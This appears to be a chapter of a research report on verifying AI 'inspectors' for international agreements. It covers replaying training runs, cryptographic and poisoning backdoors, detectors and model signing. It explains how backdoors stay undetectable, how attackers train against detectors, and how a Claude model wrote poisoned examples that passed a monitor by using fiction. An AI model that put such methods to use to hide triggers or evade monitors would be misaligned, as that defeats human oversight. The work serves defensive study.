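Other projects have made results repeatable with much less overhead than Gensyn, but for narrower purposes. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant routines, which give the same result for an input whatever else the chip is processing in the same batch. According to Hatta, the overhead for generating text was about 62% in the first version and about 34% after the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, integrated the routines. *Detent* (2026) describes a refinement that keeps several batch-invariant routines and chooses among them without regard to the batch.

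Batch-invariant routines alone do not make a model's output repeatable when the number of GPUs changes. Zhang and colleagues solved this by adding numbers in a fixed pattern of pairs, both within each chip and between chips. They gave Qwen3-8B competition mathematics problems under 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. With ordinary software, the model produced an average of 12 different answers to each problem, one for each combination. Batch-invariant routines reduced the average to 7.87, and adding the fixed pattern reduced it to one. With both measures, the model took 22% to 63% longer to respond than with ordinary software.

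Developers have their own reasons to want repeatable arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, one system typically generates answers and another uses them to update the weights. If the two systems calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, the updates no longer fit the model that produced the answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, with 1.7 billion weights, on school mathematics problems. It reached 73% accuracy when the two systems agreed exactly, compared with 60% under ordinary conditions. This is a single experiment, but if the benefit also appears in larger models, repeatable arithmetic may spread without pressure from auditors.

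*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes repeatable arithmetic throughout the training and inference systems of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, "with minimal performance overhead". According to Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's matrix library with its own, mostly avoided splitting sums, and gave each part of the chip a separate place to store its subtotals so that the software could combine them in a fixed order.

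If DeepSeek's description is right, repeatability doesn't require most of Open-1B's slowdown. But DeepSeek wanted only its own systems to agree, for debugging and more consistent training. Gensyn's routines also have to give the same results on ordinary processors and Apple's chips, and Donaghy and colleagues say they could still make the routines faster. DeepSeek's methods also don't let outsiders repeat its training, which would require the training data as well as the weights.

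Badash and colleagues move the extra work from the trainer to the checker. Their system, Hawkeye, leaves the original computation unchanged and reproduces a GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. NVIDIA does not publish all the details of that arithmetic, so the researchers worked them out from chosen sums. In one test, two large products cancel and a tiny third one remains. By shrinking the third product until it vanished from the result, they found how many bits the GPU keeps. Other tests showed where the GPU rounds and which numbers it adds first.

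Badash and colleagues' simulators matched the GPUs in all of 100,000 randomly generated products of 16-by-16 matrices. But they are slow, taking between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Apple processor. By a common rule of thumb, a typical Open-1B step requires as much arithmetic as nearly 300,000 such products, so one such processor would need about five months per step. The researchers have not yet optimized the simulators for speed. They also leave other operations, such as a language model's attention mechanism, to future work, so Hawkeye cannot yet replay a training run.

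A checker would also need to know how the software arranged the work before sending it to the chip. Yang and colleagues inferred this for NVIDIA's matrix library and wrote their own version. It gave the same bits as NVIDIA's in every test on three types of GPU, except where a bug they found in NVIDIA's library affected the result. A checker with both kinds of knowledge could reproduce matrix products from a run that nobody had designed to be repeatable.

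### Replaying a sample of steps

Repeating a whole training run costs at least as much as the original. Hatta considers it unreasonable to demand this for models with a trillion weights, and would accept checks in which outsiders repeat only parts of the training.

In the simplest version, the trainer commits to a record of every step, and a verifier then replays some steps at random. If the verifier replays each step with probability *q* and always recognizes a false step when replaying it, the chance that *k* false steps all go undetected is (1 − *q*)^*k*.

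| False steps | Chance that all escape, 1% replayed | Chance that all escape, 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.00003 |
| 500 | 0.007 | about 10⁻²³ |

Random replay thus reliably catches a trainer who cheats throughout a run, and it takes little compute. It is nearly useless against one false step, because a verifier would have to replay 99% of the run to have a 99% chance of catching it.

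An earlier method, proof-of-training-data (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), looked for traces of the data in the model itself. Language models briefly fit the examples they have just seen unusually well, so a verifier with a series of checkpoints can test whether the declared data left traces in roughly the declared order. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that the declared data leaves the same traces even if the trainer adds other examples. In their tests, the 2023 method could not reliably detect such additions.

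### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma combine random replay with a record that is hard to falsify. A program runs beside the training software and handles each step as follows:

1. Before the step, record short fingerprints of the weights, the data and the optimizer state (running averages that help determine how far each weight moves).
2. After the step, record fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
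3. Derive a random number from these records, using a secret key. In Liu and Sharma's tests, this selected 1% of the steps for replay.
4. If the step is selected, run the declared training code again from the same starting point and compare the results.
5. Sign the record and link it to the previous one with a hash.

The trainer has to commit to a step's result before learning whether the program will replay that step, so they can't cheat only on unchecked steps. The verifier reads the signed record and doesn't repeat any of the training. The replays run on the trainer's own hardware, so results don't have to match across different kinds of chips. The record also contains hashes of short stretches of the training data, which let a verifier check whether the data included a particular passage.

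Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, as Gensyn found. Liu and Sharma instead multiply each matrix of weights by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns and hash the much smaller result, which they call a sketch. If the sketch reduces a row of 1,000 weights to 10 numbers, changing 10 or fewer of those weights will always alter at least one of the numbers.

Liu and Sharma try to close the gap that plain replay leaves by requiring each step to start from the fingerprints that the previous one ended with. A trainer can't pause the recorded run, alter the weights and continue, because the records would no longer fit together. The trainer also can't easily offer a different set of weights at the end. In one test, Liu and Sharma altered a trained model of 100 million weights while trying to keep its sketch the same, and the sketch still exposed every altered version they report.

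But the sketches don't help much when the false step is itself in the record. If the trainer uses undeclared examples in one step and truthfully records the resulting weights, the fingerprints before and after will match those of the neighboring steps, and only a replay can reveal the fraud. For one false change to the weights, Liu and Sharma prove that the chance of escaping detection is at most about 1 − 0.01*g*, where *g* is the smallest fraction of the weights that a change must affect to leave the sketch intact. Since *g* can't exceed 1, this limit is never below 0.99, and it approaches 1 if the change can be small.

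Liu and Sharma rely mainly on an attacker having to falsify many training steps. They added, removed and swapped training data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning, and replaying 1% of the steps detected the changes almost every time. However, they spread the changes evenly over the run. A typical Open-1B step processes 1,152 sequences of text, so an attacker could put several hundred poisoned examples into a single step and have a 99% chance of escaping replay. Poisoning concentrated in one step might not have a lasting effect on the model, but these tests didn't cover that case.

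A cheater might also repeat the whole run until one attempt escaped detection. The protocol allows only one registered attempt, and Liu and Sharma say a cheater would need about 100 full runs on average to escape detection. That would be true of runs with about 460 false steps, but with only one false step, 99 out of 100 first attempts would go undetected.

The overhead is small. Liu and Sharma trained models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest, which they split between two GPUs, took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This setup was favorable because the GPUs spent much of their time exchanging data, and the record-keeping could happen during those exchanges.

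The low overhead depends on trusting the part of the program that holds the secret keys and signs the records. This part runs on the trainer's own machine, and software disguises its inner workings. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer, who controls the rest of the machine, can't copy, alter or imitate it. A trainer who did could sign a false record of the entire run, and replaying more steps would not expose it, because the same program reports the results of the replays. Liu and Sharma had an AI model, Kimi K3, try to produce a false record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a full professional audit and don't claim that the component is completely secure. That may be good enough for a research leaderboard, the system's intended use, but a state that wanted to cheat on an agreement could spend far more than eight hours on the problem.

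### Proofs that need no trusted program

A zero-knowledge proof would let a verifier check training without trusting a program on the trainer's machine. The trainer proves mathematically that the declared code, run on data they have committed to, produced the weights. Others can check the proof without seeing the data. Because the proof covers every step, hiding one false step would be as hard as hiding 500.

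These proofs still require too much computation for large training runs. Liu and Sharma cite zkDL (2025), a system that needs just under a second per step for a network of 10 million weights. Open-1B has about 160 times as many weights and took 80,957 steps. At one second per step for every 10 million weights, the proofs would take about 150 days, more than five times as long as the training did. This estimate assumes that the time depends only on the number of weights, but it also depends on how much data each step uses. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argue in a 2026 paper that zero-knowledge verification is possible even for the most advanced models, but according to Liu and Sharma, the paper offers a formal outline of a method that requires dedicated hardware.

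The rounding problem would remain even with faster proofs. Badash and colleagues point out that such proofs require a deterministic computation, so the parties would still have to agree on exactly how the machines add.

### What a match establishes

If every step of a training run matches on replay, the auditors know that the final weights came from the data, code, seed and starting weights used in the replay. If a party secretly adds mislabeled records of its own forbidden activity to an inspector's training, the affected steps won't match, and an auditor who repeats the whole run will find the first mismatch. But if those records are already in the dataset that everyone approved, every step will match, because the run used the approved data.

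Auditors can be certain which data a model learned from, but they still have to work out what it learned. Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they write that an audit lets people be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" in a model.

The starting weights need the same attention as the data. Liu and Sharma make no claim about what an attacker may have hidden in them, and assume that the verifier can inspect them. Open-1B avoids the problem by starting from random numbers that anyone can regenerate from the seed. Developers who build an inspector will often retrain an existing model instead, since that needs far less data and computing power. Even if the retraining is perfectly repeatable, it can carry over a backdoor from the original model, unless someone can audit that model's training too.

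## Hidden behavior in weights: theory and experiments

Replaying the training can't expose a backdoor that came from the starting weights or the approved data. Finding such a backdoor requires examining the finished network, which is much harder than reviewing a program.

A reviewer who suspects that a program skips certain records can look for the instruction that skips them, which is somewhere in the source even if the programmer disguised it. In a network, the same behavior can depend on small changes to millions of weights, each of which also affects ordinary decisions. The weight file contains only numbers, without names or comments. The payload in xz's test files was just as unreadable, but a readable script had to extract it before it could run.

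Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from malware in a model file. Malware can run as soon as someone loads the model, and ordinary scanners can search for it. A backdoor in the weights needs no malicious code, because the model has learned to behave differently when its input contains a trigger. For an inspector, the trigger might be a phrase in a log entry that makes it answer "no breach".

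### What a million passed tests prove

The obvious way to examine a network is to test it. Suppose the inspector correctly handles *n* records drawn at random. If its true failure rate on such records is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, or three in a million after a million passed tests.

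But a cheater chooses records deliberately, not at random. Suppose the backdoor responds to one specific 40-bit pattern. There are 2⁴⁰ possible patterns, about 1.1 trillion, so a million random tests have about a one-in-a-million chance (10⁶/2⁴⁰) of finding the right one. The inspector would almost certainly pass, and the testers' bound would be correct, but the cheater could get any forbidden record through by adding the pattern. Finding it by trying patterns one after another, at a thousand tests per second, would take about 17 years on average.

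An attacker can use longer triggers with little extra effort. A language model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences. Testers can improve their chances of finding a trigger by guessing what an attacker would choose, but for some backdoors there is a proof that no practical choice of tests will help.

### Undetectable by queries

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it withheld from the company. But the company may have a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it.

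In their definition, an honest training procedure returns a classifier, while a dishonest one returns a backdoored classifier and a key that lets the attacker turn any input into a nearby input that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two classifiers apart, where "efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

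The strength of this guarantee depends on what the examiner can access. An examiner with query access can only submit inputs and read the outputs. One with full access also has the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that full access includes everything a query-only examiner can check, so a backdoor that goes undetected under full access meets a stricter standard.

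An attacker can put a backdoor in any classifier so that no one can detect it through queries alone. The attacker adds a routine that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature, and overrides the normal answer when the signature is valid. Nobody without the private key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, and seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which digital signatures also require.

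Further training might not remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but the usual training steps no longer change its weights.

An examiner with access to the weights might notice the signature-checking routine, which the basic design does not hide. The examiner still could not produce an input that activates the routine, but finding it would be reason enough to reject the inspector.

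### Undetectable with full access

Hiding a backdoor from someone who has every weight is harder, and the 2022 proof covers only narrow types of network. The main one uses random Fourier features. Its first layer consists of random weights *g*₁ to *g*ₘ, which stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights *w*₁ to *w*ₘ. For an input *x*, the classifier's answer is the sign of

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)), summed from *i* = 1 to *m*.

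Here ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of *g*ᵢ and *x* and adding the results, and *b*ᵢ is a random shift.

The dishonest trainer draws the first-layer weights from a distribution that looks like ordinary random noise but has a regular pattern in one secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts each term in the inner parentheses by a whole number plus about a half. The whole number doesn't affect the cosine, but since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), the half changes the sign of every cosine, and so of the answer.

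To detect the pattern, an examiner would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of lattice problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. If those problems are as hard as they seem, no efficient examination of the weights and training data can reveal the backdoor. But anyone who sees the same input before and after the attacker alters it can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other.

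### When only the random numbers are corrupt

In this construction, the trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The trainer could still give a client a valid proof that the training followed the program, and a replay that started from the trainer's random numbers would match at every step.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, or that the trainer could prove they were properly drawn. Several servers could also generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest. A public seed such as Open-1B's helps too, though the trainer should not choose it alone.

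These remedies suit a trainer who provides only computing power. If the trainer also provides expertise, for example by designing the network or selecting its data, the problem is much harder, and the 2022 paper leaves it open.

### How far the theorems reach

The full-access proof does not cover the kinds of network people would probably choose for an inspector. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof applies only to single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. Most practical networks have many layers and adjust all of them during training, and it is unknown whether the hidden pattern would survive that. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report another weakness: someone without the key can find misleading inputs at least as effective as those the key produces.

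Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction works in deep networks. The first layer must be random and fixed, and must compress *n* input numbers into *m* numbers, where *m* is less than *n*. The later layers can do almost anything, as long as they don't magnify or shrink differences between their inputs too much. Again, the attacker changes only how the first layer's random numbers are generated.

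The result is stronger in one respect, because even an examiner with unlimited computing power can hardly tell the backdoored network from an honest one. The examiner's advantage over guessing is at most about √(*m*/*n*). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the first layer would have to compress its input ten-thousandfold to lower this bound to 1%.

The key here is a list of numbers, *z*. For any input *x*, the network gives almost the same output for *x* and *x* + *z*, although the two inputs are far apart. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find such pairs. A cheater might use this to make a forbidden record look like a harmless one, but *z* is fixed, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that *x* + *z* will be a record anyone wants to hide.

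*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) apply similar ideas to modern image classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the evidence that these backdoors are undetectable is partly experimental or assumes the examiner has limited computing power. For language models, the known full-access construction requires indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling programs that is far too inefficient to use in practice.

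### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without first looking for germs, and a user might be able to clean a network in the same way. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, build on an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo *n* gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, the user does the following:

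1. Choose a random number *u*.
2. Ask the program for *x* + *u* and for *y* − *u*.
3. Ask the program to add those two results, so that *u* cancels out.
4. Repeat with new values of *u* and take the most common answer.

The user never asks the program to add *x* and *y* directly, so a fault planted on that one sum does no harm. All three answers in a round are right about 61% of the time, and with enough rounds the most common answer is almost certainly correct.

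For a classifier, the user replaces a question about one suspicious input with questions about random inputs and combines the answers. This requires no assumption about the network, however malicious, but the true answers must follow a suitable mathematical rule. The 2024 proofs cover answers close to linear or polynomial functions, and a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. There is little reason to expect the line between permitted and forbidden activity in a data center to have such a simple form.

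The 2022 paper proposes averaging a classifier's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. This defeats triggers that are much smaller than the alterations. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can use a larger trigger or corrupt the answers for all the inputs around the target.

Experiments have not solved the problem of removing backdoors either. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a program that the US intelligence community's research agency started in 2019 to study backdoors. The program's methods reduced the danger, but defenders could not be certain that a treated model was free of backdoors.

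### An image matcher with a second purpose

The experiment closest to a corrupted inspector involved software for finding illegal images. Perceptual hashing turns an image into a fingerprint that stays similar after small edits. Under some proposals, phones would use these fingerprints to check images against a database of known illegal content before encrypting and sending them. The phones would be meant to report only copies of images in the database.

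Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, trained one network both to match copies of images and to recognize a particular person's face. The network did not work as a general face detector or face-recognition model, so an auditor testing for those abilities would not have found its second purpose. Adding a single illegal-looking image to the database switched that purpose on. Someone could then use phones running this software to help locate the targeted person.

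An inspector with such a fault would report too much instead of too little. Limiting its output to a few permitted answers would not prevent this, because a photograph of the target would produce "match", which is one of the permitted answers. Testing the network with the original database would not expose the fault, so auditors would have to control changes to the database as strictly as changes to the weights.

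### How few poisoned examples are enough

Jain and colleagues controlled the whole training process. An attacker with less access may still be able to use data poisoning, which means adding examples to the training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, which would make large training sets safer. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of documents as about 250. At 1,000 tokens each, they would make up about a millionth of the largest training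 set. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which is how developers would probably update an inspector.

Harmful training examples don't have to look harmful, so reviewers could miss them even if they screened every one. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to write training examples that would make a small experimental model misbehave broadly and would also pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practice against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behavior in fiction and role-play.

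The game was deliberately one-sided, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defenses. But parties to an inspection agreement might play a similar game, because each would want to know how the other screens its training examples, and whoever has the screening program can practice getting past it.

### Clean data that completes a backdoor

Testing a batch of examples by training a model on it can also give false reassurance. Clarke and colleagues told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting examples contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on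 none of the others.

Extra training does not explain this. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the full mixture produced no German, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean data produced at most 4%.

Clarke and colleagues think the clean examples remove an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model could link the German habit to either. Linking it to the task requires a smaller change to the model, because the task makes up most of each example. The habit then stays hidden in conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. The clean lists contain the same task without the habit, so the model links the habit to the name instead.

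They express this as a simple regression model. The share of the habit that appears in conversations containing the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀)),

where *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ the number of clean ones, and *q* how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger. With 5,000 poisoned examples, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. With unrelated clean data, it stays at 0.03. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness to the measured 72% is not evidence for the model.

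Another of their experiments used a small network that reads handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 training images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled all of them 7. The trained network misread 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. When they added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 to the training set, the network misread 60.5% of the patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. It almost never made this mistake without the patch.

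If two parties each supplied half of an inspector's training data, one party's examples could therefore pass every test alone but produce a backdoor when combined with the other party's honest examples. Auditors would have to test a model trained on the whole set, and even then they might not know the trigger. Removing the names from the number lists eliminated the effect in all nine versions the researchers tried. They suggest standardizing features that reveal an example's source, such as templates and tags, but have not yet tested this as a defense.

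### What a poisoning attacker cannot hide

An attacker limited to poisoning can't use some of the cryptographic methods that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on examples. If training on those examples produces a model that recognizes the attacker's triggers, the training procedure has learned the rule that defines them. A defender with the weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

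Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when recovering the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem.

The experiments agree with the theory, and neither contradicts the 2022 proofs, in which the attacker tampers with the program or its random numbers. Kaneko's result also does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimized. Its main practical limit is that the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which an inspector's auditors might not have until they catch someone cheating.

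### Detectors in 2026

Without such examples, auditors have to look for other traces. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) observe that backdoored language models tend to memorize their poisoned examples. Their scanner gets the model to reproduce parts of those examples, then uses them to search for triggers. It looks for unusual patterns in the model's outputs and attention heads, the components that determine which parts of a text affect one another.

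*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor's trigger in a fine-tuned model without running it. The auditor subtracts the trusted base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Much of the result reflects the base model rather than the backdoor, so the auditor repeats the measurement on about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base and looks for the token that stands out most compared with those models. With the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

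An auditor who can only send queries can feed each output back to the model as its next input and wait for the backdoor to appear. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested this on six models. The table gives the results for the three methods. The figures for Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

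| Method | What the testers had | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model, but no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful output | 36 of 41 with a fixed output | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar | The weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tuned models | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models, in a separate test |
| *Output-to-Input Loops* | Queries only | A trigger in 2.16% of attempts | 2 in 1,185 attempts on clean models |

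The samples of clean models are too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. If none of *n* clean models causes an alarm, the upper limit on that rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 21% for 13 models and 39% for six.

An auditor using only queries would need about 137 attempts for a 95% chance of finding a trigger, if every attempt had the average chance of success. In that many attempts, about one clean model in five would cause a false alarm. Both observed false alarms came from Llama-3.2, so the rate for other models may be lower.

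An attacker who knows the detector can also train against it. Khilar did so by adding the detector's measurement to the training objective as a penalty. The backdoor still worked every time, and the detector no longer ranked the trigger first in any of the models. Another attack left the examined layers untouched, then filled them with other changes. It defeated the detector in all 16 models but also ruined some of the backdoors.

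Triggers that depend on meaning are also a problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive writing about a fictional world. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner requires memorized material to appear in a model's output. To test for this, the researchers sampled 512 texts from the model, and only one was related to the backdoor.

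Auditors of an inspector have the advantage of knowing that its harmful behavior would usually be a missed breach, but this may not help much. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested methods that start from a known harmful behavior and search for the circumstances that trigger it, such as the year being 2028. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A backdoor can be triggered by something other than the input. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one that activates when someone fine-tunes the model. An inspector with such a backdoor could pass every test before a routine update and fail afterward, even if the fine-tuning data was clean.

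Auditors could instead watch an inspector's internal activity while it works. In experiments cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis*, simple classifiers reading that activity could tell when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Given one case of misbehavior and one ordinary case, they ranked the pair correctly more than 99% of the time. Researchers had deliberately backdoored these models, so the figure may not hold for an attacker who trains the model to evade such monitoring.

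### From small models to large ones

Poisoning has been shown to work across a wider range of model sizes than much of the research on detection covers. Souly and colleagues found that larger models were no better protected, up to 13 billion weights, though the largest current models may behave differently. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned language models with about 4 and 8 billion weights, mostly by training small add-on sets of weights, and have not tested full fine-tuning of larger models.

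Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner worked on models with up to 14 billion weights, but methods that read only the weights seem to do worse as models grow. Khilar cites an earlier weight-reading method that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Khilar's main tests used models with fewer than half a billion weights. Reese and colleagues also found that weight analysis was much less effective on large models than on small ones. Searching for inputs that activate a backdoor did better in TrojAI's later rounds, but required far more computation.

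The parties could choose an inspector smaller than the best general-purpose models. A small network would be easier to examine, but it might interpret complicated records less well.

Auditors who find a trigger may still be unable to prove that anyone planted it. TrojAI's researchers found that networks can develop similar weaknesses by themselves when they learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. A party whose training examples caused an inspector to overlook a certain kind of record could say it had made an honest mistake.

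## Releasing an inspector's weights: the defenses applied step by step

Nobody can yet certify a network as safe by examining its weights. Parties who distrust each other therefore have to control how they train and release an inspector, and some of the tools for this already exist.

### Signatures for model files

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues explain in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025) that nothing on public collections such as Kaggle and Hugging Face indicates that an uploaded model is the one its developers meant to release.

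A model usually consists of several files, including weights, settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the signer lists the hash of every file and signs the list. Signing every file matters for an inspector because its settings may include the score above which a record counts as a breach. Someone who raised that score from 0.5 to 0.99 could keep the inspector from reporting breaches without changing its weights.

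NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. It signs them just before publication, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing at both points. If the model were signed only at publication, the signature would be applied to the altered file. NVIDIA's examples of signed models include Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, so NVIDIA's signature can show which file NVIDIA published but not how Meta produced it. NVIDIA's instructions also have users download the certificate from the same service as the model, whereas rival governments would want to exchange their keys in person.

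Developers can also sign statements about how they trained a model or how it scored on a test. The signature shows who made the statement, and users decide whether to believe it. If the statement turns out to be false, the Coalition for Secure AI expects users to trust its signer less. That may work in a market with many suppliers, but governments that share an inspector can't easily replace one another, so they need to be able to check the statement before they install the model.

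### Three machines that must agree

In Cankaya's proposed system for verifying AI agreements, at least three isolated clusters of computers screen the same randomly chosen records of a data center's activity. The data center's owner trusts one cluster, the verifier another, and a third party the last. The clusters come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible. A result leaves the isolated area only if all the clusters agree, and a disagreement starts an investigation. The security hardware can also check that both the owner and the verifier have signed the screening software.

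This arrangement protects against a corrupted computer but not a corrupted inspector, because all three clusters will return the same wrong verdict if they load the same backdoored weights. Cankaya lists backdoors among the open problems, along with prompt injection, in which text inside a record acts as an instruction to the model reading it.

A backdoor also undermines the statistics of random checks. Cankaya calculates that 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation if 0.1% of the records contain one. That assumes the inspector detects every violation in the records it checks. If it detects half of them, the chance falls to 78%. If a trigger makes it miss all of one party's violations, the chance of catching that party is zero, however many records the verifier checks.

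Cankaya cites an early inspector agent by Hausenloy and Li that used a Claude model. The agent used measurements such as power use, memory and temperature to judge whether a computer was training a model or running one. But Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights or training data, so a rival government could not replay the training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think an AI system that all parties trust could check complicated claims without revealing secrets, though they add that this would require favorable developments in AI technology.

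### Apple's two-jurisdiction rule

In August 2021 Apple proposed checking photos that people uploaded to iCloud against fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. To keep a government from adding other images to the database, Apple (2021) planned to include a fingerprint only if at least two child-safety organizations, under different governments, had each submitted it. All users would get the same signed operating system with the same database. Apple would publish a hash of the database for users to compare with the one on their phones, and outside auditors could confirm that it contained only entries the organizations had in common. Apple would learn of matches only after an account had about 30 of them, and a person would review the images before Apple reported anyone.

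Critics replied that Apple could drop the rule under government pressure, and that two friendly governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could arrange for their organizations to submit the same image. Auditors could confirm that an entry was on both lists but not what it showed, because the images were illegal to share. The rule also covered only the database. Having two organizations approve each entry would not have revealed a hidden second purpose in the network that computed the fingerprints, like the one Jain and colleagues built into theirs.

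Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). In a letter quoted in TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023), Apple's director of user privacy and child safety wrote that the company had concluded it could not build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users".

The two-jurisdiction rule was meant to stop any one organization from widening the search, but it did much less to stop one from narrowing it. If only two organizations took part, either could keep an image out of the database by not submitting it. Such omissions may be the greater danger between rival states, since each would want the inspector to miss its own violations.

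The rule also can't apply directly to training data, because different parties will rarely submit identical examples. The nearest equivalent is to require someone other than the contributor to approve each example.

### One release, from proposal to installation

Suppose three governments, A, B and C, use an inspector to look for forbidden training runs. A finds that version 7 overlooks runs split into many small jobs, and proposes a version 8. The release could proceed as follows:

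1. A submits labeled examples of split-up runs, and B and C add their own. Each example names the written rule it illustrates, and a party other than its contributor approves it.
2. The parties publish one hash that covers the examples, the rules, the training program, the exact software versions, the starting weights and a shared set of tests. Each party also publishes a hash of its own private tests.
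3. They draw a random seed together.
4. A trains version 8, starting from version 7's weights, and records a hash after every step.
5. B and C each replay the whole run on their own machines.
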